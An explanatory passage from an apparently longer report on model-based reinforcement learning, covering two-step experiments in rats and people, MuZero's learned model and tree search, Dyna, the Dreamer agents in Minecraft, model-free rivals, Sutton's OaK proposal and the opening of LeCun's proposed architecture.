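It is unclear when the brain uses its model. After a reward on the blue screen, a learner could immediately raise the stored value of B, because B usually leads there, and then choose B on the next trial by comparing stored values. A planner that looks ahead when it has to choose would also pick B. In one version of the task, the later stages showed faces, tools, body parts and scenes, which produce different patterns of brain activity. Twenty people did this version in a scanner, and more model-based choices were associated with activity representing the coming stages at the time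 of the decision. This correlation is evidence, though not proof, of looking ahead for at least some choices.

A rat might also have learned a rule that needs no forecast. It could treat the place and result of the last trial as part of its present state. If it has just had water on the left, and didn't know beforehand which side was good, there is an 80% chance that the left is the good side. Choosing the port that usually opens the left side then brings water about 61% of the time, compared with about 39% for the other port. A model-free learner could discover this by trial and error and learn to choose the port that usually opens the left side after getting water there. If that water had followed a rare transition, the rat would switch ports, as a planner does. Rats get far more practice than people, so they have plenty of time to learn such rules.

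The conclusions drawn from the task also depend on small details of its design and on the mathematical model fitted to the data. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (2018) shows by simulation that under some payment schemes even a model-free learner produces the pattern usually taken as proof of planning. In *Deliberation and Procedural Automation on a Two-Step Task for Rats* (2018), four possible endings shared two physical places, and some rats may have mixed them up. *Active inference and the two-step task* (2022) tried a model from a different theory, in which agents act partly to reduce their uncertainty about the world. This model beat the standard mixture only on the magic carpet and spaceship data, where people were most model-based.

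The successor representation, which stores where actions tend to lead, is especially hard to rule out. In the rat task it would contain the same fixed probabilities a planner would use, 0.8 and 0.2. Only the rewards change, and an agent using the successor representation can adjust to those as fast as a planner can. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to change where the actions lead, as in the example of the rebuilt hallway. In two studies that did this, people adapted better to changed rewards than to changed routes, as the successor representation predicts. But they also adapted to some of the changed routes without retracing them, which the successor representation alone can't account for, so the best explanation combined stored predictions with some planning.

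## MuZero, which searches with a learned model before each move

MuZero, which DeepMind presented in a 2019 preprint and in *Nature* in 2020, is the standard example of an agent that learns a model and searches with it before each move. The experiments on people and rats left it unclear whether the brain looks ahead at the moment of choice. It is easier to tell with a program, because its programmers wrote the search and researchers can switch it off to see what gets worse.

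MuZero's predecessor, AlphaZero, played Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) at a superhuman level, but its programmers had given it the rules, which it used to work out the position after each move it considered, list the legal moves and recognize the end of a game. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) replaced the rules inside the search with a neural network that learns from play. MuZero still receives the list of legal moves in the real position. Within its search, it could move a rook diagonally or play on after checkmate, but it soon learns not to consider illegal moves because they never occur in the games it trains on.

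### Three learned functions

MuZero's network has three parts:

$$s^0=h(o_1,\dots,o_t)\qquad (r^k,s^k)=g(s^{k-1},a^k)\qquad (p^k,v^k)=f(s^k)$$

The *representation function* $h$ turns the observations so far, $o_1$ to $o_t$, into a hidden state $s^0$, which is a large array of numbers. In Go, the input is the last eight board positions. In Atari video games, it is the last 32 screens and the actions that led to them, because an action in these games may have no visible effect.

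The *dynamics function* $g$ is the world model. From a hidden state and an imagined action $a^k$, it predicts a reward $r^k$ and the next hidden state $s^k$, where $k$ counts the imagined steps. The *prediction function* $f$ takes a hidden state and outputs a policy $p^k$, which is a probability for each action, and a value $v^k$. MuZero looks five moves ahead by applying $h$ once and $g$ five times. It never produces a picture of the imagined boards or screens.

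### One search, step by step

A search consists of many simulations, 800 per move in the board games and 50 in Atari. Each simulation starts at the present hidden state and follows a path of imagined actions until it comes to one that the search hasn't tried yet. At every state on the way, it takes the action with the highest score:

$$Q(s,a)+P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_bN(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}\left[c_1+\log\frac{\sum_bN(s,b)+c_2+1}{c_2}\right]$$

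$Q(s,a)$ is the average result of the simulations that have taken action $a$ in state $s$, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of those simulations. $P(s,a)$ is the probability the policy gives to $a$, and the sums run over all actions $b$ available in that state. The first term favours actions that have turned out well, while the second favours actions that the policy recommends but the search has rarely tried. Schrittwieser and colleagues set $c_1$ to 1.25 and $c_2$ to 19,652, so the square bracket stays close to 1.25, reaching only about 1.29 after 800 simulations.

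When the simulation reaches an untried action, the dynamics function computes the reward and the new hidden state, the prediction function evaluates that state, and the search adds it to its tree. The search then goes back up the path. For each action, it sums the predicted rewards from that action onward and the discounted value of the new state, and includes this total in the action's average.

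Suppose MuZero is solving a puzzle where the only reward is 1 for a solution. Rewards aren't discounted, so a value is roughly a chance of success. MuZero can choose A or B, and its policy gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Untried actions start with an average value of 0. A and B tie in the first simulation, and in this example the search picks A.

| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Action taken | Value of the new state | Average for A | Average for B |
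|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.71 | B | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 1.23 | B | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 1.18 | B | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The state after A looks fairly good at first. The second simulation goes one step further down that branch and finds a state worth only 0.1, which lowers the average for A to 0.3. For the third simulation, A scores 0.3 + 1.25 × 0.6 × √2/3 = 0.65, while B, still untried, scores 1.25 × 0.4 × √2 = 0.71. The search switches to B, finds a good state there and continues to choose B in later simulations.

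MuZero then acts by the visit counts, not by the averages:

$$\pi(a)=\frac{N(a)^{1/T}}{\sum_bN(b)^{1/T}}$$

The search took A twice and B three times. At a temperature $T$ of 1, MuZero chooses B with a probability of 60%. In Atari, $T$ falls to 0.25 late in training, which would raise the probability to 84%. MuZero is unlikely to choose an action whose high average comes from a single simulation.

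### What the model learns to predict

Before the search, the policy gave A a probability of 60% and B 40%. After the search, B has 60% of the visits and A has 40%, and MuZero trains its policy toward these proportions. The next time MuZero reaches a similar position, the search starts from a better guess and can use its simulations on something else.

For training, MuZero takes a stretch of stored play and has the model imagine five steps from its start, using the actions the agent really took. It then adjusts all three functions together to reduce the total error:

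$$l_t(\theta)=\sum_{k=0}^{K}\bigl[\,l^r(u_{t+k},r^k)+l^v(z_{t+k},v^k)+l^p(\pi_{t+k},p^k)\,\bigr]+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $K$ is 5. The three terms in the bracket measure errors in reward, value and policy, and the last term keeps the network's parameters $\theta$ small. The targets are the actual reward $u$, a value target $z$, and the visit proportions $\pi$ from the search at that moment. In board games, $z$ is the final result. In Atari, it is the sum of the real rewards over the next several steps plus the search's value estimate for the state after them, which is TD learning with a longer stretch of real experience.

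The formula has no term for the next screen or board, so MuZero's hidden state can leave out whatever doesn't help to predict reward, value or policy. By contrast, a model that predicts sensory input has to account for every pixel, including clouds drifting across the background. Google DeepMind (2020) gives the analogy that knowing an umbrella keeps you dry is more useful than modelling the pattern of raindrops. Researchers call a model *value-equivalent* if plans have the same value in it as in the real world, even if it predicts everything else badly.

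MuZero's model can leave out information that the agent later needs. Suppose one lever leads to a disgustingly salty taste and another to an equally disgusting bitter one. A model that predicts tastes must distinguish the two, but MuZero could use the same hidden state for both, since both are worth −10. If the agent then ran short of salt, its model might not contain which lever led to salt, information the rats in the Dead Sea experiment needed to change their behaviour. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that a model can be much simpler than the world if it only has to be right for a few policies and value functions. As it has to be right for more of them, fewer models qualify, until only the true one is left.

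MuZero might also fail the revaluation test in the two rooms. When the experimenter places it in the left room, it learns that the room it observes is now worth 0. But when it searches from the starting point, it evaluates the hidden state that the dynamics function produces for an imagined trip Left, and the training formula doesn't require this state to resemble the one produced by observing the room. If the two are similar, the search will also give the imagined state a low value. Otherwise, MuZero may go Left. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier study in which MuZero's imagined transitions diverged significantly from real ones. EfficientZero, a successor from 2021, also trains the dynamics function to predict the next hidden state, which should make this failure less likely.

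### Results in board games and Atari

By the end of training, MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, without being given the rules. In Go, it also benefited from more search time than it had in training. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained it with about 0.1 seconds of search per move and tested it with up to 10 seconds, and it still played about as well as AlphaZero, which searched with a perfect model of the game.

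MuZero also learned to play 57 Atari games, where the best earlier programs were model-free. On a scale where 100% is a human tester's score, its median was 2,041%. The previous best, a model-free program called R2D2, had a median of 1,921%, and MuZero beat it in 42 of the 57 games. A second version, which searched positions from its old games again to get new training targets, reached a median of 731% with only 200 million frames of play per game. The best model-free result with that much experience was 431%.

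These programs differ in many ways besides having a model, so Schrittwieser and colleagues ran a closer comparison on Ms. Pacman. They kept the network size and amount of training the same but replaced MuZero's training objective with Q-learning and removed the search. The Q-learner did as well as R2D2, but it improved more slowly than MuZero and ended with a much lower score. They suggest that search results are better training targets than the noisy, biased estimates that Q-learning trains on. The experiment supports this for only one game, and because they changed the training objective and the search together, it doesn't show how much the search contributed.

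### What the search contributes

MuZero uses its search to produce training targets, to choose actions while it gathers experience, and to choose actions after training. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) separated these uses by training versions of MuZero on eight tasks, including Atari games, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a small board and the control of simulated bodies. They scored an untrained network as 0% and full MuZero as 100%.

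| Where MuZero used the full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (training targets from one step of look-ahead) | 46.7% |
| Training targets | 68.5% |
| Gathering experience | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both of these and the final test | 100% |

Most of the benefit of planning came during training. Searching before each move in the final test added only about ten points, and much of that came from two tasks, Go and swinging up a two-jointed pendulum. In the other tasks the trained policy did nearly as well alone, presumably because it had already learned what the searches had found. The agents also learned to play reasonably well with search trees only two steps deep, even in Sokoban and Go.

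More search sometimes lowered scores. When Hamrick and colleagues gave trained agents 625 simulations per move, the median score was 4.7 points lower than with the usual number, possibly because the model's errors add up along longer paths. Replacing the learned model with a perfect simulator gave a median gain of about two points, so the model was only part of the problem. When they then replaced MuZero's selective search with one that tries every action equally, performance collapsed even with the perfect simulator. This search reached states that the policy would normally avoid, and the value function, which had little training on them, often gave bad positions high values.

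Hamrick and colleagues used new mazes in a simplified Pac-Man to test the common argument that a model helps an agent cope with unfamiliar situations. Searching with the learned model helped very slightly. Searching with a perfect simulator helped more, but the agents still did much worse than they would have after training on the new mazes. A search that stops before the game ends relies on stored value estimates, and those were also wrong in the new mazes.

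To test the learned model, Jinke He and colleagues trained 80 MuZero agents on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a simulated spacecraft, and playing the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards the model predicted for sequences of actions with the rewards those sequences actually produced. The predictions were very accurate for a step or two but got worse over longer sequences. They were also worse for sequences the agent was unlikely to choose.

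This limits how much an agent can improve by planning, because a better policy has to act differently from the current one. In the first two tasks, models from early in training gave very inaccurate evaluations of the better policies that the same agents learned later. If a model underestimates the value of a good plan, searching with it for longer won't help.

He and colleagues also had the agents search without guidance from the policy, and removed the value function so that performance depended entirely on the model. The agents did poorly on the pole task and failed completely on the other two. They did much better with guidance from the policy. This is usually explained by the policy saving time by directing the search toward promising actions, but He and colleagues found that it also keeps the search among familiar actions, where the model is accurate.

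He and colleagues suspect that the model may mainly help the network represent values and policies well, much as extra layers would. Still, their complete agents, which included the value function, scored substantially higher with search than without it throughout training, though the value function may account for some of the gain. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) shows that, under a modest assumption, training with a variant of MuZero's formula pushes the model toward correct values for the agent's *own* policy. This guarantee is weaker than a planner needs, which is consistent with what He and colleagues found.

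### Later versions

Most of MuZero's direct successors date from 2021 and 2022. They extended it to games of chance, to large or continuous sets of actions, and to learning from recorded data alone. One of them, Gumbel MuZero, changed how the search picks actions. It plays Go well with only two or four simulations per move, according to He and colleagues. DeepMind also adapted MuZero to video compression. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats MuZero as the main example of search with a learned model.

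Several papers from 2026 try to get the benefit of planning with less search. *How Much Planning Is Enough?* (2026) is about reducing the search and computation needed to plan with a world model, and *Beyond Action Prediction* (2026) is about learning to plan in a hidden state space without search. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) keeps the tree search but changes the model to represent objects separately. DiscoRL, which the *‘MuZero’ directory* on Gwern.net lists under 2025, automates the discovery of RL algorithms. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), most RL research is still model-free, and some neural networks learn to look ahead and so avoid a slow tree search. MuZero established that an agent can plan well with a learned model, but whether the agent needs an explicit search for every move is still an open question.

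### How far the likeness to the brain goes

Byrnes named MuZero as a forerunner of the AGI he expects. In both, reward trains a value function that a search uses to find actions. His remark that MuZero would act at random forever if its reward were always zero follows from the training formula. Every value target would shrink to zero, so all the average values in the search tree would end up equal. The visit counts would then just follow the policy, and the policy would be trained to match itself. It might come to favor some actions arbitrarily, but nothing would make those actions better than others.

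MuZero's plans can also become habits, like Byrnes's trip to the candy shop, because MuZero trains its policy on the results of its searches and can often play well without searching after enough training. In Atari games, it did well even with a single simulation per move, which amounts to following the policy directly.

The world models are less alike. The one in Byrnes's account learns from sensory input, so it includes much that has never mattered for reward and that MuZero's model could leave out. MuZero also has only a single value and no counterpart to the other Thought Assessors.

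The searches differ even more. MuZero runs its simulations one after another, but it keeps a running average and a count for every branch and compares them all when it moves. In Byrnes's proposal, the brain considers one thought at a time and keeps no such record. He gives his imaginary fish a quarter of a second to consider the reef, and at that rate 800 simulations would take more than three minutes. A brain can manage with far fewer because one thought can cover many actions. "I'll go to the shop for candy" covers a whole trip, whereas each step in MuZero's tree is one board move or one video game action.

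## Dreamer, which trains its policy inside a learned model

Planning helped MuZero mostly during training, and on many tasks its trained policy did nearly as well without a search. Dreamer, a series of agents by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, never searches when it acts. It uses its model only to produce imagined experience, and its policy learns from that much as it would from real experience. The idea goes back to Dyna, a design that Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern RL, introduced in 1990.

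### Dyna and the two rooms

A Dyna agent learns from each real step as a Q-learner does, and also records the outcome in its model. It then takes some imagined steps. For each one, it picks a state and an action, gets the expected reward and next state from the model, and updates a stored value with the same TD rule it uses for real steps. When it has to act, it only looks up what it has stored. Sutton's *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* (1991) calls this fully reactive because no planning comes between perceiving and acting.

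In the two-room example, the Q-learner went Left by mistake five times and earned 0 instead of 6 each time, so it missed out on 30 in total. A Dyna agent with the same stored values can simulate those five trips before its next real choice. The simulated trips lower the value of Left below that of Right, so the agent goes Right on the first real trial.

Five imagined trips are also enough when the experimenter rebuilds the left hallway, a change the successor representation could not handle. The agent has learned that the hallway is now worthless, and each imagined trip moves its estimate of Left's value closer to the hallway's new value. But this works only if the agent happens to rehearse Left. Sutton's early programs chose their imagined steps at random, and in a large world most of those steps would have nothing to do with what the agent had just learned.

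In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton tested Dyna in a maze of six by nine squares with a reward only at the goal. For every real step, the agents took 0, 10 or 100 imagined ones. Agents that took 100 had generally found the shortest path by their fourth trip. Halfway through the second trip, an agent without imagined steps had learned only the last move before the goal, while an agent with 100 had learned which way to go from much of the maze.

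He then changed the maze. When he blocked the short path and opened a longer one, the versions built on Q-learning found the new route after about 800 steps. A version with a separate policy and value function earned almost nothing more in the 2,000 steps that he gave it. In another test he opened a shortcut and left the old path alone. Only one version found the shortcut, and it had an exploration bonus, which treats an action as if it paid

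$$r+\epsilon\sqrt{n}$$

where $r$ is the ordinary reward, $n$ is the number of steps since the agent last tried the action, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The agent also applied the bonus in its imagined steps, so the attraction of a neglected corner spread back through the maze. The price was slightly less reward while the maze stayed the same, because the agent kept going off to check on things.

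### How DreamerV3 learns

Sutton's programs kept every state in a table, which is hopeless when each state is a video image. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, which *Nature* published in 2025, presented a third version of Dreamer that learns a compact description of what it observes and does its imagining there. The core of the model has three parts:

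$$h_t=f(h_{t-1},z_{t-1},a_{t-1})\qquad z_t\sim q(z_t\mid h_t,x_t)\qquad \hat z_t\sim p(\hat z_t\mid h_t)$$

The memory $h_t$ carries forward what has happened so far, including the last action $a_{t-1}$. The encoder $q$ combines this memory with the current observation $x_t$ to produce a code $z_t$. The predictor $p$ predicts the code from the memory alone, giving $\hat z_t$. Other small networks use the memory and code to predict the reward and whether the episode will continue, and to reconstruct the observation.

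Training reduces three errors at once. The first is the error in reconstructing the input and predicting the reward and the end of the episode. The second is the mismatch between the predicted code and the encoder's actual code, which is used to adjust the predictor. The third is the same mismatch, used to adjust the encoder so that its codes become easier to predict. Hafner and colleagues give this third error a tenth of the weight of the others, and ignore both mismatch errors once they are small. Without these limits, the encoder could make the future trivially easy to predict by leaving most of the information out of the code.

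To practise, Dreamer takes a moment from its stored experience, encodes it and continues from there in imagination. The actor picks an action, the model predicts the next code and the reward, and this repeats for 15 steps. No images are necessary. The critic then learns from the imagined sequence, using a target that runs backwards from its end. With the usual indices, and for steps that don't end the episode, the target is

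$$R_t=r_t+\gamma\,\bigl[(1-\lambda)\,v_{t+1}+\lambda R_{t+1}\bigr]$$

where $r_t$ is the predicted reward for the step, $v_{t+1}$ is the critic's value for the next imagined state, and $R_{t+1}$ is the target already calculated for that state. At the last imagined state, the critic's own value stands in for everything beyond. The constant λ (lambda) sets how far the target relies on the imagined rewards and how far on the critic's opinion along the way. Dreamer uses 0.95.

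Suppose the critic values each of three imagined states at 0.2, and the third action brings a reward of 1 and ends the episode. If we ignore the discount factor, which is close to 1 at 0.997 per step, the target for the third state is 1. For the second it is 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 1 = 0.96, and for the first it is 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.96 = 0.92. The reward therefore affects the targets all the way back to the first state at once, whereas in the two-room example its effect moved back one step per visit.

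The actor learns from the same numbers. The critic predicted 0.2 but the first action led to 0.92, so the actor becomes more likely to choose that action in that state. It also receives a small bonus for keeping its choices varied.

In the real environment, Dreamer encodes what it observes and samples an action from the actor, without looking ahead. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes this as doing the computation for planning during training. Dreamer's behaviour after a revaluation therefore depends on whether its actor has trained since then. Once Dreamer has visited the empty left room, its model can predict that the reward has gone, but its actor still favours Left until it has practised from the starting point with the corrected model. If the programmers stop training as soon as Dreamer leaves the room, it will go Left again.

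### Results across 150 tasks and in Minecraft

Hafner and colleagues ran DreamerV3 on more than 150 tasks in eight collections, with the same settings except for network size and the amount of training per step. They compared it with PPO, a widely used model-free method, and with methods that other researchers had tuned for each collection. In the percentages below, 100% is a human player's score. The means for the two sets of control tasks are calculated from the individual task scores, because the preprint's summary rows swap the labels "mean" and "median".

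| Tasks | Steps or frames of experience | DreamerV3 | PPO | A specialized rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 Atari games (median) | 200 million | 830% | 180% | MuZero, 693% |
| 30 tasks in 3D worlds (mean, capped at 100% per task) | 100 million | 71.4% | 35.9% | IMPALA, 66.3% after 1 billion |
| 16 games with randomized levels (normalized mean) | 50 million | 66.0 | 42.8 | PPG, 64.9 |
| 20 control tasks from images (mean of the 20 task scores) | 1 million | 786 | 206 | DrQ-v2, 705 |
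| 18 control tasks from body measurements (mean of the 18 task scores) | 500,000 | 754 | 215 | D4PG, 733 |

Dreamer beats PPO by a wide margin everywhere, but its lead over the specialized methods is often small. In the 3D worlds, it stands out for needing less experience. IMPALA, a model-free agent, needed ten times as much to get close to Dreamer's score, though with a hundred times as much it reached 85.1%, well above Dreamer. PPO is also a weak baseline when experience is scarce, because it makes only three passes over each batch, whereas Dreamer trains on each stored step about 32 times or more in the Atari and 3D tasks. Some of Dreamer's advantage may therefore come from reusing experience rather than from training on imagined experience.

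Dreamer scored 0.01 out of 1 on tests of exploration, while Bootstrapped DQN, a model-free method, scored 0.68. A model learned from experience leaves out rewards the agent has never found, so more practice inside the model doesn't help the agent find them.

The best-known result comes from Minecraft, a video game in which players dig up materials and make tools from them. Getting a diamond takes experienced players about 20 minutes and requires eleven earlier milestones, from collecting a log to making an iron pickaxe. Hafner and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for each milestone, including the diamond. They also simplified the controls so that agents could craft each item with a single action and break blocks more easily. All ten of their Dreamer agents found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play. None of the agents trained with PPO, IMPALA or Rainbow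 (another model-free method) found any. Even at the end of training, though, Dreamer got a diamond in only 0.4% of its episodes.

Each run took about nine days on one graphics processor. VPT, an earlier OpenAI agent that also reached diamonds, took nine days on 720 processors and relied on recordings of people playing. But VPT played using an ordinary mouse and keyboard.

In Minecraft, Dreamer imagines only 15 steps ahead, which is three quarters of a second at the game's 20 steps per second. Later rewards influence the actor only through the critic's value estimates, which also have a limited range. With a discount factor γ of 0.997, a reward 17 seconds away keeps about 37% of its weight, and a diamond 20 minutes away keeps practically none. The agent still reaches the diamond because it is also rewarded for obtaining the log, the planks and the pickaxes on the way.

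Hafner and colleagues also tested Dreamer on 14 tasks while preventing either the reconstruction of observations or the prediction of rewards and values from shaping its codes. Its performance depended mostly on reconstruction, which MuZero doesn't use. This is good evidence that learning to predict the world helps. But the model may help mainly by giving the actor and critic a good description of their situation, and this experiment can't separate that from the benefit of imagined practice.

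### Dreamer 4 and recorded play

Dreamer 4 is a more direct test of imagined practice. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it on 2,541 hours of recordings of hired players and did not let it play the game while it was learning. It first learned to predict the video from the players' actions. It then learned to copy those actions and to predict rewards for 20 tasks, such as obtaining a particular item. Finally, it practised inside its own model by RL.

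Dreamer played 1,000 hour-long test episodes in new worlds, using mouse and keyboard. It made an iron pickaxe in 29% of them and got a diamond in 0.7%, or about seven episodes. An agent built on Google's Gemma 3, a model trained on text and images, learned only to copy the players and made the iron pickaxe in 11%. The version of VPT that learned without live play trained on 270,000 hours of web video and mostly got no further than making sticks.

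The most informative comparison is between Dreamer 4 before and after its imagined practice. Beforehand, the agent had the same world model and could copy the players, but it reached the milestones less often and more slowly, so the difference comes from practising in the model. People still did part of the long-range planning, since the agent followed a fixed sequence of task prompts from one item to the next during the test. Training also took far more computing power than DreamerV3's, using between 256 and 1,024 of Google's specialized processors.

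Research continues on both versions. *DiffDreamer* (2026), a paper on quadrotor flight, uses DreamerV3 as the representative model-based method. *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (2026) uses a different kind of predictor and trains a policy for the Atari game Boxing inside it, starting from recorded play.

### How much a model-free learner can do

A model-free agent can also learn more from the experience it already has, usually through *experience replay*, in which it stores its past steps and trains on them again. Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, argue that replay shares many of the properties people associate with a model. Replay counts as planning if planning means using more computation, but no new data, to improve predictions and behaviour. Other researchers had recently shown that an agent with a learned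 model could master several Atari games with little data. Van Hasselt and colleagues got better results with an agent that only replayed its stored steps.

The two-room example illustrates their point. A Q-learner that remembers walking Left into the left room can replay that memory five times. Because the room is now worth 0, the replays lower the value of Left below that of Right, as happened with Dyna. The first choice after a revaluation therefore distinguishes a planner from a plain Q-learner, but not from one that replays its memories.

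The two do give different results if the agent also replays old memories of collecting 10 in the left room. Those memories push the room's value back up, whereas an up-to-date model no longer predicts that reward. Unlike a memory, a model can also predict the result of an action the agent has never tried in that situation, though the prediction may be wrong.

Researchers often compare data-efficient agents on 26 Atari games, with about two hours of play per game. The scores and computing times in the table come from Hafner and colleagues. The table also shows how many games each agent played better than the human player. DreamerV3's count follows from its published scores, and the other counts come from *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023).

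| Agent | Use of the model | Mean score | Median score | Games above human | GPU days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | Only to shape the network | 62% | 40% | 6 | 0.1 |
| IRIS | Imagined practice | 105% | 29% | 9 | 3.5 |
| DreamerV3 | Imagined practice | 125% | 49% | 7 | 0.1 |
| EfficientZero | Search before each move | 190% | 109% | 14 | 0.6 |

EfficientZero, the successor to MuZero, has the best scores but uses about six times as much computation as DreamerV3. It also restarted levels early during training, so the comparison is not entirely fair.

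*Bigger, Better, Faster* introduced a model-free agent, BBF, that beat the human player in 12 of the 26 games. It uses no search and no imagined practice. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the change that helped most was a larger network, followed by more updates for each observation, which is van Hasselt's kind of planning. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) points out that size alone wasn't enough. The textbook ranks an extra training task lower. This task, taken from SPR, teaches the network to predict its own future codes. So BBF does train a small predictor, but it never uses it to try out an action.

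Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025) built MR.Q around that borrowing in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. MR.Q learns codes by predicting what will follow, then runs model-free learning on top of them. The researchers want the codes to be informative enough that something close to a weighted sum of their features gives the value. MR.Q never plans or simulates a sequence of events. With a single set of hyperparameters, it was competitive with both specialized and general methods on several standard benchmarks. It also had fewer parameters than the general model-based agents, and trained and ran much faster.

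By the definitions in this report's first section, MR.Q is model-free even though it has a model, because it doesn't use the model to choose actions or to supply experience for its policy. Its results, like BBF's, suggest that a world model helps largely by giving the agent a better description of its current state. Agents with world models have also gained from methods that don't need a model. *Uncovering Untapped Potential in Sample-Efficient World Model Agents* (2025) reports the best data efficiency so far among agents that have a world model but don't search with it. It credits additions such as replaying the most useful memories more often, which works just as well in model-free agents.

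Imagined practice has its clearest advantage when the agent can't try actions in the real environment. A half-trained robot, for example, can break something. Dreamer 4 learned without such real-world trials. Replaying recorded experience would limit a learner to the actions the recorded players happened to take.

### Errors in imagined experience

Imagined experience is only as good as the model, and mistakes early in a sequence affect everything after them. Suppose a model tracks a robot's position and adds an error of 1 centimetre at each step, while any error already there grows by a tenth. After $k$ steps the total error in centimetres is

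$$1+1.1+1.1^2+\dots+1.1^{k-1}=\frac{1.1^k-1}{0.1}$$

The total error is about 32 centimetres after 15 steps and almost 12 metres after 50. If errors added up without growing, the totals would be 15 and 50 centimetres. This is a good reason for DreamerV3 to stop predicting after 15 steps and use the critic to estimate the rewards after that.

The Dreamer 4 team had a person play inside several models of Minecraft to show what such errors look like. In Oasis, an earlier model, the player could place a few blocks of a wall before large structures appeared that nobody had built. The player completed 5 of 16 tasks in Oasis and 14 in Dreamer 4's model. That model's memory still covers less than ten seconds, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes change into other objects. Hafner and colleagues slightly blur the past frames given to the model so that small flaws in its own output don't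 disrupt its later predictions.

A policy trained inside a model also learns, unintentionally, to exploit the model's mistakes. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) calls this "model exploitation". Suppose ten plans are all worth 5, and the model is equally likely to rate each one 1 too high or 1 too low, independently of the others. The chance that it overrates at least one is 99.9%, and the agent will then choose an overrated plan. Errors are usually larger in unfamiliar situations, so the highest scores may be where the model is least accurate.

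An agent that also acts in the world can correct its model by trying a plan the model overrates. Dreamer 4 could not do this during training, so Hafner and colleagues penalized it for acting very differently from the recorded players. Half of the data for learning to act came from successful stretches of play. A model trained on those stretches would have predicted success too often, so they trained Dreamer 4's model on an ordinary sample of the recordings.

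Another approach is to keep the model up to date with the policy. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes World-VLA-Loop, which improves robot policies by RL in a video model and then trains the model on what the improved policy does. A fixed model fails most often in situations that only the changed policy reaches. Jinke He and colleagues found the same problem when they used MuZero's model to evaluate policies that were better than the one it had learned from.

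### Sutton's OaK proposal

None of these remedies extends an agent's planning from a fraction of a second to 20 minutes. In talks since 2025, Sutton has proposed a design called OaK, for "options and knowledge", that would plan in much larger units. An *option* is a way of behaving together with a condition for stopping, as galtay explains in notes on one of the talks. "Walk to the door until you reach it" is an option. Knowledge is what the agent learns about where it ends up after completing an option.

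The value of an option is the discounted rewards along the way plus the discounted value of the state where it stops, which is the same sum a planner calculates for an imagined path. An ordinary planner has to imagine every step to calculate this sum, but a model of the option predicts the total reward and the final state directly, so errors have fewer chances to build up. If a route to a diamond consisted of twelve options and the model predicted each outcome correctly 95% of the time, it would get the whole chain right about 54% of the time. To do as well over 24,000 single steps, a model would have to be right 99.997% of the time at each step.

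Someone still has to choose the options. Hafner and colleagues kept the twelve milestones of an earlier Minecraft competition for DreamerV3 and supplied the sequence of tasks for Dreamer 4. OaK is supposed to find its own options in five steps, listed in an MIT CSAIL announcement. The agent creates a new feature of the world, sets itself the problem of achieving that feature, learns to solve it, learns a model of what the solution leads to, and plans with that model. In Minecraft, a feature might be having a pickaxe. The agent would learn how to get one, how long that takes and what it uses up, and from then on treat "get a pickaxe" as a single move.

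In Byrnes's account, the brain already has something similar, since the thought of going to the shop for candy covers the whole trip. OaK also resembles his account in that it keeps learning. *The OaK Architecture* (2025), from the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), describes the design as model-based RL and says that all its parts learn continually. Each learned weight has its own learning rate, which the agent also learns. Sutton doesn't want learning to stop after a training phase. According to The Tech's (2026) report on a lecture at MIT, he thinks the world is too big for designers to work out the right abstractions in advance, so an agent has to discover them while it runs.

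Hafner and colleagues see the same gap, and list the automatic discovery of goals that break up long tasks as future work for Dreamer 4. OaK is still an outline that draws on many separate pieces of research. Choosing features may be its hardest part, because an agent could set itself endless problems that are solvable but useless. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience.

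## LeCun's proposed architecture, which plans with little reinforcement learning

Sutton wants agents to discover their own large units of planning while they learn from reward. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was chief AI scientist at Meta until late 2025, also wants agents to plan in large units, but he relies much less on reward. His position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), proposes an agent that learns how the world works mainly by watching it, and then plans with what it has learned. The paper describes a design rather than a working system.

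### The modules

A perception module estimates the current state of the world from sensor data. The world model predicts how that state will change, including how the agent's own actions would affect it. An actor proposes sequences of actions, and a short-term memory stores states and how good or bad they were. A configurator sets up the other modules for the current task.

The sixth module computes a cost, a single number for how uncomfortable the agent is. A cost is a reward with the sign reversed, so the agent tries to keep it low:

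$$C(s)=\sum_i u_i\,IC_i(s)+\sum_j v_j\,TC_j(s)$$

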